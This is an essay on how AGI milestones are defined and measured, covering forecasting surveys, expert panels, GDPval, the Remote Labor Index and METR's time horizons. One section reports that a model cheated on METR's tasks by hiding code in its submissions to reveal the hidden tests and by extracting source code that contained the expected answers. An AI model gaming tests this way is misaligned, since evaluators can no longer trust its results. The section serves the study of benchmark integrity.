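AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones that leave less to interpretation. Before the first survey, Grace (2016) asked readers of the group's blog for concrete tasks that AI couldn't yet do, so that researchers could predict when AI would manage them. Her own list included beating the best human runner in a 5-kilometre race over rough terrain, and answering tech support questions as well as humans can.

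Her entries name a comparator more often than a success rate. A race against the best runner doesn't need a success rate, but "as well as humans can" does, because human support staff also fail, and their failure rate would set the standard. "Routinely" proving publishable theorems has the same weakness as "reliably" in the Metaculus question.

Readers suggested more of the missing details. One suggestion was that a robot should sort unfamiliar objects with a success rate of at least 99%, with a lower rate for an easier version of the task. Another was that a person should accept descriptions of YouTube videos as accurate, or as possibly written by a human, with a probability of 50%, 75% or 95%. Each rate would be a separate milestone with its own date.

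Some of the suggested tasks involved dealing with people. In one, the system has to respond to an irate customer, and it succeeds if either the company's management finds the response appropriate or the customer calms down. A manager may approve of a polite refusal that leaves the customer furious, so the two criteria can give different results. Another task was to write a public statement after a scandal that sways opinion more than the average statement of its kind. This test measures the effect on the audience relative to ordinary professional work, so it needs no rule about how many people must change their minds. Another suggestion was talk therapy for mild depression, with the note that an actor could play the patient if a real trial seemed unethical. An actor could rate the conversation, but the trial wouldn't show whether the therapy relieves depression.

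None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey requires a system to change someone's mind or win someone's affection. Writing a bestselling novel and providing telephone banking come closest. The survey covers persuasion mainly through one of its four occupations, retail salesperson. Among respondents asked for the probability that machines could do that job by 2043, the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

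The forecasts for specific tasks also show a problem with "every". In 2023 the combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, while the forecast for every task was 24. If solving that problem counts as a task, machines can't do every task sooner than they can solve it. The mismatch suggests that people who read "every task" picture ordinary tasks and forget the hardest ones. It doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers, because most people who gave a forecast for every task had not seen the mathematics question.

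### Which humans count as the standard

Other definitions are more specific than "human workers" about whom the machine is compared with. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, grades systems by percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Skilled adults are people who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the machine only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

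*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning and memory, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also lists ten abilities. It proposes giving people and machines the same tests, using a representative sample of adults as the human baseline, and reporting where each machine falls within the human range.

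Whether a test compares a machine with skilled adults or with all adults can matter more than the percentile it sets. Suppose one adult in a hundred can program, and everyone who can program beats everyone who can't. The median programmer would then be at the 99.5th percentile of all adults. A machine that could write only one working line of code would beat the median adult, who can't program, but it wouldn't be good enough to be hired as a programmer.

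For social skills, it is hard to say who the skilled adults are. The comparison group for seduction might be almost all adults, since nearly everyone has tried to attract someone, or only those with a reputation for it. A machine at the median of the smaller group would be formidable. Setting a percentile also requires ranking people. If one man charms a third of the strangers at a party and another charms nine in ten of his own friends, nobody can rank them until both have approached the same people.

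All three definitions mention social ability, but persuasion is at most a small part of them. *Levels of AGI* lists interpersonal intelligence among the things a good benchmark should measure. But it requires the stated level only on most tasks, so a system could be very poor at dealing with people and still qualify as competent. Hendrycks and colleagues include theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, as one part of the reasoning score. A system that lost all those points could still score 90%, though AGI requires 100%. DeepMind's framework gives social ability the most prominence, with social cognition as one of its ten abilities.

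A high score on a test of social understanding is evidence about one ingredient of persuasion, but persuasion itself still has to be tested with real people. Tests of social understanding are attractive because they have right answers. A story about two colleagues can establish what one of them believes, and a marker can check whether the system identified that belief. But knowing what someone believes is different from changing their mind. A psychologist may understand a patient's fear of flying perfectly and never get him onto a plane.

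### Letting a panel decide

A forecaster can name the people who will judge the outcome instead of writing out every criterion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In spring 2026 the institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It set the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including sales and therapy.

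The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Someone who gives an 80% chance overall, and a 50% chance by 2050 if it happens, is giving only a 40% chance by 2050. AI Impacts' dates come from curves in which every milestone eventually arrives, so 2042 and 2050 are not directly comparable.

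Forecasts about a panel are easy to misreport. An earlier question had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented the average answer, 23%, as a plain probability. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that, after criticism, the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to pick that scenario. An expert who answers 23% might be certain that 23 panelists in 100 will pick it, or might see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The chance that a majority picks it is zero in the first case and 23% in the second.

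A panel can also be one person. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. For a fixed checklist that included a two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of this by 2070. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent. They may also have expected Bostrom to say yes long before AI could replace everyone, in which case they could forecast his opinion, but it was a different event from the one people cared about.

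Panel members can ignore a video game once it stops mattering, and can consider abilities that nobody thought to list. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. Experts disagree widely even when the criterion is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, in which a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Relying on a panel adds uncertainty about who will be on it in 2050 and how they will interpret the definition.

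A test decided by a panel also has a required rate, which is the share of panelists who must agree. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. If those researchers were the panel and their forecasts came true, a majority would recognise AGI in three to five years. If only a fifth had to agree, AGI would count as existing today. It would be more informative to publish the share every year, along with the occupations in which panelists think AI still falls short, than to wait for the share to cross 50%. For a skill such as persuasion, panelists would also need experimental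 evidence on which to base their votes.

Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and OpenAI would keep making revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft until the panel verified one. OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so they had good reason to leave the decision to outsiders. But the companies' public summary neither defined AGI nor named the panelists, so an investor had little basis for predicting when the payments would stop. In April 2026 the companies revised the terms, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

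## Paid work: remote jobs, replaced staff and graded samples

Jobs are a more concrete standard than "every task" because employers already pay for the work and have some idea of when it is good enough. In 2023 three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, debated when 99% of fully remote jobs would become automatable. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

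Limiting the question to remote jobs excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, which avoids most of the argument about robots. Remote workers do their whole job through a computer, so a machine can have the same access as the person it replaces. The 99% threshold is also clearer than "most", but it makes the date of automation depend on the hardest few jobs. Two people could agree that AI will handle 90% of remote jobs by 2030 and still differ by decades about the next 9%. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, made the same complaint about defining AGI by "virtually all" cognitive tasks, comparing it to predicting when spaceships will reach "almost" the speed of light, when 99% is much harder to reach than 98%.

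The list of jobs also has to be fixed at some date. Once a cheap chatbot can do a job, people stop advertising it, so the remaining listings are for jobs the chatbot can't do. A test that used each year's current listings might always show AI failing at most of them, even after AI had taken over nearly every job on the first year's list. Jurkovic's milestone on FutureSearch's chart avoids this by counting the remote jobs that existed in 2022.

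### Automatable and automated

The term "automatable" doesn't specify how much human help an AI system may have. Suppose a system can keep a small firm's accounts, but only if a consultant first spends six months connecting it to the firm's records and an accountant checks every entry. Some forecasters would already call the bookkeeper's job automatable, while others would wait until the firm could put the system to work as easily as it hires a temp.

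Adoption can lag behind what AI is able to do, and Cotra saw a version of this gap about a year after the debate. AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at computer tasks that take people a few hours, and she shortened her timelines. But she still had little use for AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of work on their own), and a product that could book her flights and restaurant tables, which she had expected by then, hadn't arrived. Erdil also shortened his timeline, from 40 years to 30, and said that AI companies' revenue had particularly impressed him. Revenue is direct evidence of adoption but only indirect evidence of what AI could automate.

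Kokotajlo and Erdil did find a smaller event they could bet on. Kokotajlo had ideas for machine-learning experiments but didn't write code, so he needed engineers to run them. By his account, he thought AI would probably be able to replace those engineers for most of his ideas within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within fifteen. This test covers one man's workload, far less than 99% of remote jobs, but Kokotajlo would be the judge and wants to use the system as soon as it works, so slow adoption could hardly delay the result.

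### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder also depends on what an employer wants. It requires that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

Suppose the company produces 100 units of software a year with both its engineers and AI. It would produce 40 without AI and 45 without the engineers. The automated coder milestone has been reached, even though the company would still lose more than half its output if it fired the engineers. So we should expect to pass this milestone while the engineers still have jobs.

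The comparison measures more than how much the engineers need a tool. They would be very slow without a compiler, the program that turns their code into instructions a machine can run. But no company would keep its compilers and dismiss the engineers who use them, because a compiler can't write programs on its own.

One reader of the blog objected that no company faces this choice and that either option would probably ruin one that did. The reader argued that nobody could therefore settle a dispute by watching what happened, even a dispute between Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The reader also thought the threshold unclear, because layoffs could range from a catastrophe for the company to a saving it had already made. One of the authors acknowledged the weaknesses, asked for a better idea and said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

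Nobody can observe the choice, as the reader says, but the threshold is clearer than the reader suggests. It lies where the two losses are equal, however large they are. The size of each loss depends on when it is measured. Engineers who have delegated their coding to AI for three years might do badly in their first week without it and much better after six months of practice.

Another reader suggested watching for the point when spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of the payroll. Accountants could check that, but it doesn't measure how much of the work AI does. An office pays little for electricity but could do almost nothing without it. If AI became cheaper, the bill could fall while AI did more of the work. Service outages and public holidays might be more revealing. During an outage the engineers work without AI, and on a holiday AI works without the engineers, though only for a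 day or so.

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition of the automated coder, but they also disagree about what would satisfy it. Kokotajlo thinks the coder can be less reliable and handle shorter tasks. Replacing his view of the required task length with Lifland's in one version of their model moved the forecast 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029.

### Ng's test: several days on the job

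A tester could give an AI system a job and see how well it does. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" of this kind in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

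The judge doesn't reveal the work in advance, so developers can't tune a system to it as they can to published questions. The test also includes learning on the job, and the machine gains nothing by imitating typing errors. The test would therefore avoid the main faults of the original Turing test.

Ng doesn't specify the required success rate. A system that handles calls well has shown that it can work as a call-centre operator, but a claim of general ability would need tests on many jobs set by many judges. No human would pass a test that required success at every job anyone could devise. A fair test might give the same twenty unfamiliar jobs to the machine and to several professionals, then compare how many each completes. "As well as a skilled human" also needs a measure, such as the share of callers whose problem is solved, because two operators with the same training will perform differently.

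Ng wants the test partly to deflate hype, and says it would be good if every current system failed it. The test would be expensive to run at scale because each trial takes days of a judge's time. So far, researchers have mostly graded samples of finished work, which is much cheaper.

### GDPval: which piece of work does an expert prefer?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. These are the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages within each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks in O\*NET were digital, after weighting for importance, relevance and frequency. GPT-4o classified the tasks. People in the chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

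Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. Experts need about seven hours on average to complete a task.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's work against the model's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. The best model at launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

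Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that is as good as its competitor would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, each side would win 43% and the model would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that too. The labels were also less hidden than the researchers wanted, because some models had recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

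Work that loses on GDPval is often still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. In about 23% of the ratings, the expert thought the model's version was better than the human's. In nearly half, the expert found it acceptable but weaker, and in about 29%, bad or catastrophic. So about seven in ten ratings described work that an employer could have used.

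The study also shows why an employer might gain little from a capable model. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But checking its work took an expert about 109 minutes. In the researchers' simplest calculation, the expert tries the model once and redoes the whole task unless the model's version wins, which happened 39% of the time. The expected time in minutes is:

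4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360

That makes the expert only 1.12 times faster than working alone. This figure understates the gain, since many of the model's losing outputs were usable. But even if nothing needed redoing, checking would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a data company. Scale AI chose freelance work because it clearly shows what agents can do on their own.

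For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Many involve video, design, architecture or audio. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

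Evaluators see the client's brief, the input files, and the finished work from both the AI and the professional, and they know which is which. They decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

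The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects in 240. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% by value. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. The researchers also rechecked every pass and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50 projects, which is better evidence that the grades were reliable.

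Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the July update, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The difference amounts to less than one project.

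Part of the rise comes from giving the models more time, tools and money. The first agents had a default limit of one hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the others. At that limit it would cost three quarters as much as the median freelancer, and more than the cheapest ones, so a pass doesn't always mean that AI is cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues separately measure the saving, counting it only where AI succeeds at a lower price. If AI completes one $200 project for $20 and fails at four others, the cost of all five falls from $1,000 to $820, or by 18%.

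The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge that didn't open the 3D model could wrongly pass the project.

### How one model can score 71% and 2.5%

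GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at a high effort setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason for the gap is probably that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual or audio work. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the index because AI could already do many of the projects. Neither score is an estimate for remote work as a whole.

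Brand and Burnham also point to the longer time people need for the freelance projects. That explanation is weaker now that the Center for AI Safety has found that models' success on the index doesn't fall as human working time rises. Models can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, and they finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

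Whole projects are also easier to get wrong, because every necessary part has to be right. One brief asks for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts, along with lighting, electrical and flooring plans. An agent that gets each necessary part right 95% of the time, independently, will complete a 20-part project only 36% of the time. In the launch tests, evaluators found that about 36% of AI submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

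The choice of test still matters for newer models. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers professional workflows with verifiable outcomes, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. These figures aren't comparable with results from either of the other tests.

### One brief under both rules

The grading rules also differ, though not always in the expected direction. A short brief from the Remote Labor Index is for two Halloween-themed Facebook ads. They must use the client's recipe pictures and include the name of the sale, the 20% discount and the coupon code SPOOKY20. The table shows how four imaginary submissions would probably fare under each rule.

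| The AI's ads | GDPval's rule | Remote Labor Index's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and more attractive than the freelancer's | Win | Pass |
| Correct and equally attractive | Tie, which counts as success | Pass |
| Correct but slightly plainer | Loss | Pass, if a client would still accept them |
| More attractive, but with the wrong coupon code | Probably a loss, though a careless grader might prefer them | Fail |

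If the AI's ads are slightly plainer than the freelancer's, an expert who has to choose will pick the freelancer's, but a client who needs ads by Friday would happily pay for the AI's. GPT-5's "acceptable but weaker" losses on GDPval suggest that such cases are common. An acceptance rule can therefore be more lenient than a comparison, so it can't explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index are so much lower than on GDPval. It is stricter when both products are bad, because a client would reject both, while one of them can still win a comparison.

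Acceptance seems the better criterion for a forecast about jobs, because employers need to know whether they can use the work they get, and they don't usually need the best available. Preference is more useful for tracking whether models are overtaking professionals.

### Work that changes another person

Both tests grade work that can be delivered as a file. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, and its tasks come with the necessary context. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The Remote Labor Index has no coaching, recruiting or customer service. It excludes projects that involve working with the client or a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

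GDPval's list of occupations can hide this gap. It includes sales representatives and agents in property and finance, who earn about $207 billion of the $3 trillion in wages, and nurses and social workers, who earn about $388 billion. Together they account for about a fifth of the total. But in one of the sales tasks, an account manager prepares a price quote for a prospective client as a spreadsheet. An expert can judge whether the quote is accurate and well presented without anyone deciding to buy.

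A salesperson has to get customers to buy, a negotiator has to win concessions, and a nurse sometimes has to calm a frightened patient. These results all depend on how another person responds, so the test needs that person as well as the worker. It also needs a comparison, because some customers would have bought anyway. A tester could randomly assign similar customers to an AI or a human salesperson, then count the purchases and, a month later, the returns. Researchers have already measured fundraising by how much money people gave.

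Many of these jobs are fully remote, so they belong in the 99% that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were forecasting. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at work the index leaves out. Brand and Burnham expect that if AIs score high on such tests, workers will delegate more and spend more time planning and checking. A salesperson might hand every quote and spreadsheet to an AI and still spend the day talking to customers.

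## METR's time horizons: how the required success rate changes the result

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each give one success rate for a whole collection of tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, instead picks a success rate, such as 50% or 80%, and reports the length of task that a system completes at that rate. METR calls this length a time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes a person.

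The researcher Richard Ngo had proposed a similar scale in 2023, comparing AI systems with experts who have a fixed amount of time for a task. A one-month AGI, for example, would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours (167) for the same task. Only the people have a time limit.

On Ngo's scale, a system can pass at one minute and fail at one day, so the scale doesn't require a single line between AGI and everything before it. But it still depends on who the experts are. A physicist who has spent thirty years on string theory can answer in a second a question that would take an equally clever newcomer months. Anyone who uses the scale has to specify how much the experts know before they start the task.

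### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with the idea and describe how METR turned it into a measurement. They began with 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, which takes three seconds, is to pick the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

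The researchers then timed skilled people on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Next they ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. (METR now launches six runs per task.) Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

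chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it gives 80%.

A time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its latest figures, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

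### Whose working time?

The people METR timed were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew little about the project before they started, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

People who already know a project finish tasks in it much faster. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real tasks from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The AI models of the time failed it every time in about 30 runs, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. An employer who wants to replace an experienced maintainer should therefore expect the horizon, measured in that maintainer's time,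 to be much shorter than METR's figure.

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were rated at eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of these.

The comparison also leaves out how often people fail. On tasks that take a minute or more, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. By METR's method, the people had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme gave people a reason to drop hard tasks early. That seems likely, but a five-hour horizon still doesn't show that a model is as reliable as a person on five-hour work, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take and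 chooses the required success rate separately.

### One model at four required rates

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Tasks therefore had to be about one-eleventh as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

The logistic curve is easiest to extend to 99% using odds. A 50% chance of success is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. On this curve, each fourfold increase in the required odds divides the time horizon by 10.7. The horizon is two and a half minutes at 16 to 1 (94%), 14 seconds at 64 to 1 (98.5%), and about 7 seconds at 99 to 1 (99%).

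The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and it determines the horizon at any other success rate p:

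horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% the multiplier is 0.32, and for 99% it is about 1/70. The table applies both curves to Opus 4.5.

| Required rate | Logistic curve through METR's two figures | Constant chance of failure, fitted at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon for Opus 4.5, so the last row is an extrapolation. Its two values differ by a factor of almost 40 because they assume different curves. The 27 minutes isn't independent evidence against Ord's model, because METR calculates both of its figures from a single fitted curve. The 50% figure is also uncertain, as METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours.

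Requiring a higher success rate makes the forecast date later. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the recent doubling time of the 50% horizon at four months. If that pace continued and the curve kept its shape, models would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any given length about 14 months after reaching 50%. They would reach 99% about two years after 50% on Ord's model, and almost four years after on the logistic curve.

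The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons remains in newer models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR gives only a lower bound at 50% because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's model between 8 minutes and an hour. That test used different tasks and didn't let the model write out its reasoning before answering, so the two models' horizons can't be compared to tell whether Astra is behind Mythos Preview.

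### Why longer tasks fail more often

Ord's explanation is that a long task has many steps and one failed step can ruin the whole task. Experiments with tasks built from repeated steps are often consistent with this explanation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that a constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the remaining cases, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then abruptly failed.

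METR's tasks are more varied, and the simple model has fit them less well. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The results persuaded Ord that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. If so, his original model is too optimistic about tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, which are the ones that matter to anyone who needs high reliability.

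The hourly failure rate can appear to decline because some tasks are easier than others, even if agents don't become steadier as they work. Suppose an agent never fails on half of the tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate calculated from these totals falls from 25% to 17% to 10% because the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, although the rate doesn't change within any task.

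Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. Under those assumptions, Zhao finds no evidence that the rate falls for any model, and some evidence that it doesn't fall for the five strongest models in the original data.

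Long tasks may also involve harder kinds of work. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests treating the length of a task like the rating of a chess opponent. A stronger opponent is harder to beat even if the game has no more moves. This account gives a logistic curve and fits the data about as well as Ord's.

The 99% horizon is still uncertain. Hamilton points out that even the best systems make some random errors on short tasks. If an agent fails 2% of its tasks however short they are, it has no 99% horizon, and both columns of the table overstate its performance.

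### When the model cheats

Although METR's tasks are scored automatically, the time horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended mostly on a human decision about how to treat cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

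METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It calculated the 50% horizon under three rules.

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

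METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Counting cheating as failure seems right for an employer, who wants the work done as instructed, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Excluding the cheating runs avoids that problem only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. In this case, excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting the runs as successes measures how well the model can get past the scoring program, which is a different ability from doing the task as described.

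Unlike a proof checker, a set of hidden tests checks only part of the work, so an agent that learns what the tests are can write a program that passes them and does little else. METR therefore uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR publishes a result.

Even when a model works honestly, METR has to decide what counts as success. It scores some tasks between 0 and 1 and sets a passing score, usually to match what a person achieved. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They prefer the stricter passing score because an average of 50% is easier to reach than matching human performance half the time. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

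### How many trials a high rate needs

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Showing with 95% confidence that a single success rate is at least 99% takes at least 299 independent runs, even if none fails. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 0.99^n chance of completing n runs without a failure, and this first drops below 5% when n is 299. An agent with a lower success rate would have an even smaller chance.

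The same calculation requires only 5 straight successes to show a success rate of at least 50% and 14 to show 80%, but 2,995 to show 99.9%. A single failure makes the test longer, so an agent that fails once needs 473 runs to show 99%.

An agent that only just meets the standard will also usually fail this test. If its true success rate is exactly 99%, it has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 2,800 runs. A tester who sets a high required rate should therefore say whether the agent's true rate only has to meet it or the test results must also show that it does.

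METR's six runs per task are far too few to show high reliability on any one task. Even if the agent succeeds in all six, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 61%. Pooling runs from many tasks gives a larger sample, but the result then describes the collection of tasks rather than each task in it. Running one task 299 times would provide little evidence about other tasks, just as 299 sales to one loyal customer would provide little evidence about customers in general.

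Errors in the test matter more as the required success rate rises. If two tasks in a hundred have a broken scoring program that rejects correct answers, a perfect agent scores 98%. That barely affects a 50% horizon but makes a 99% horizon impossible to measure. The human times are also least meaningful for the shortest tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

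### Once in several attempts, or every time

A 50% success rate across a group of tasks doesn't show how likely the agent is to succeed at each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference shows up when an agent gets several attempts. The table gives two imaginary agents that both succeed in half of their runs.

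| Agent | Succeeds in one run | Succeeds at least once in four | Succeeds all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 50% | 94% | 6% |
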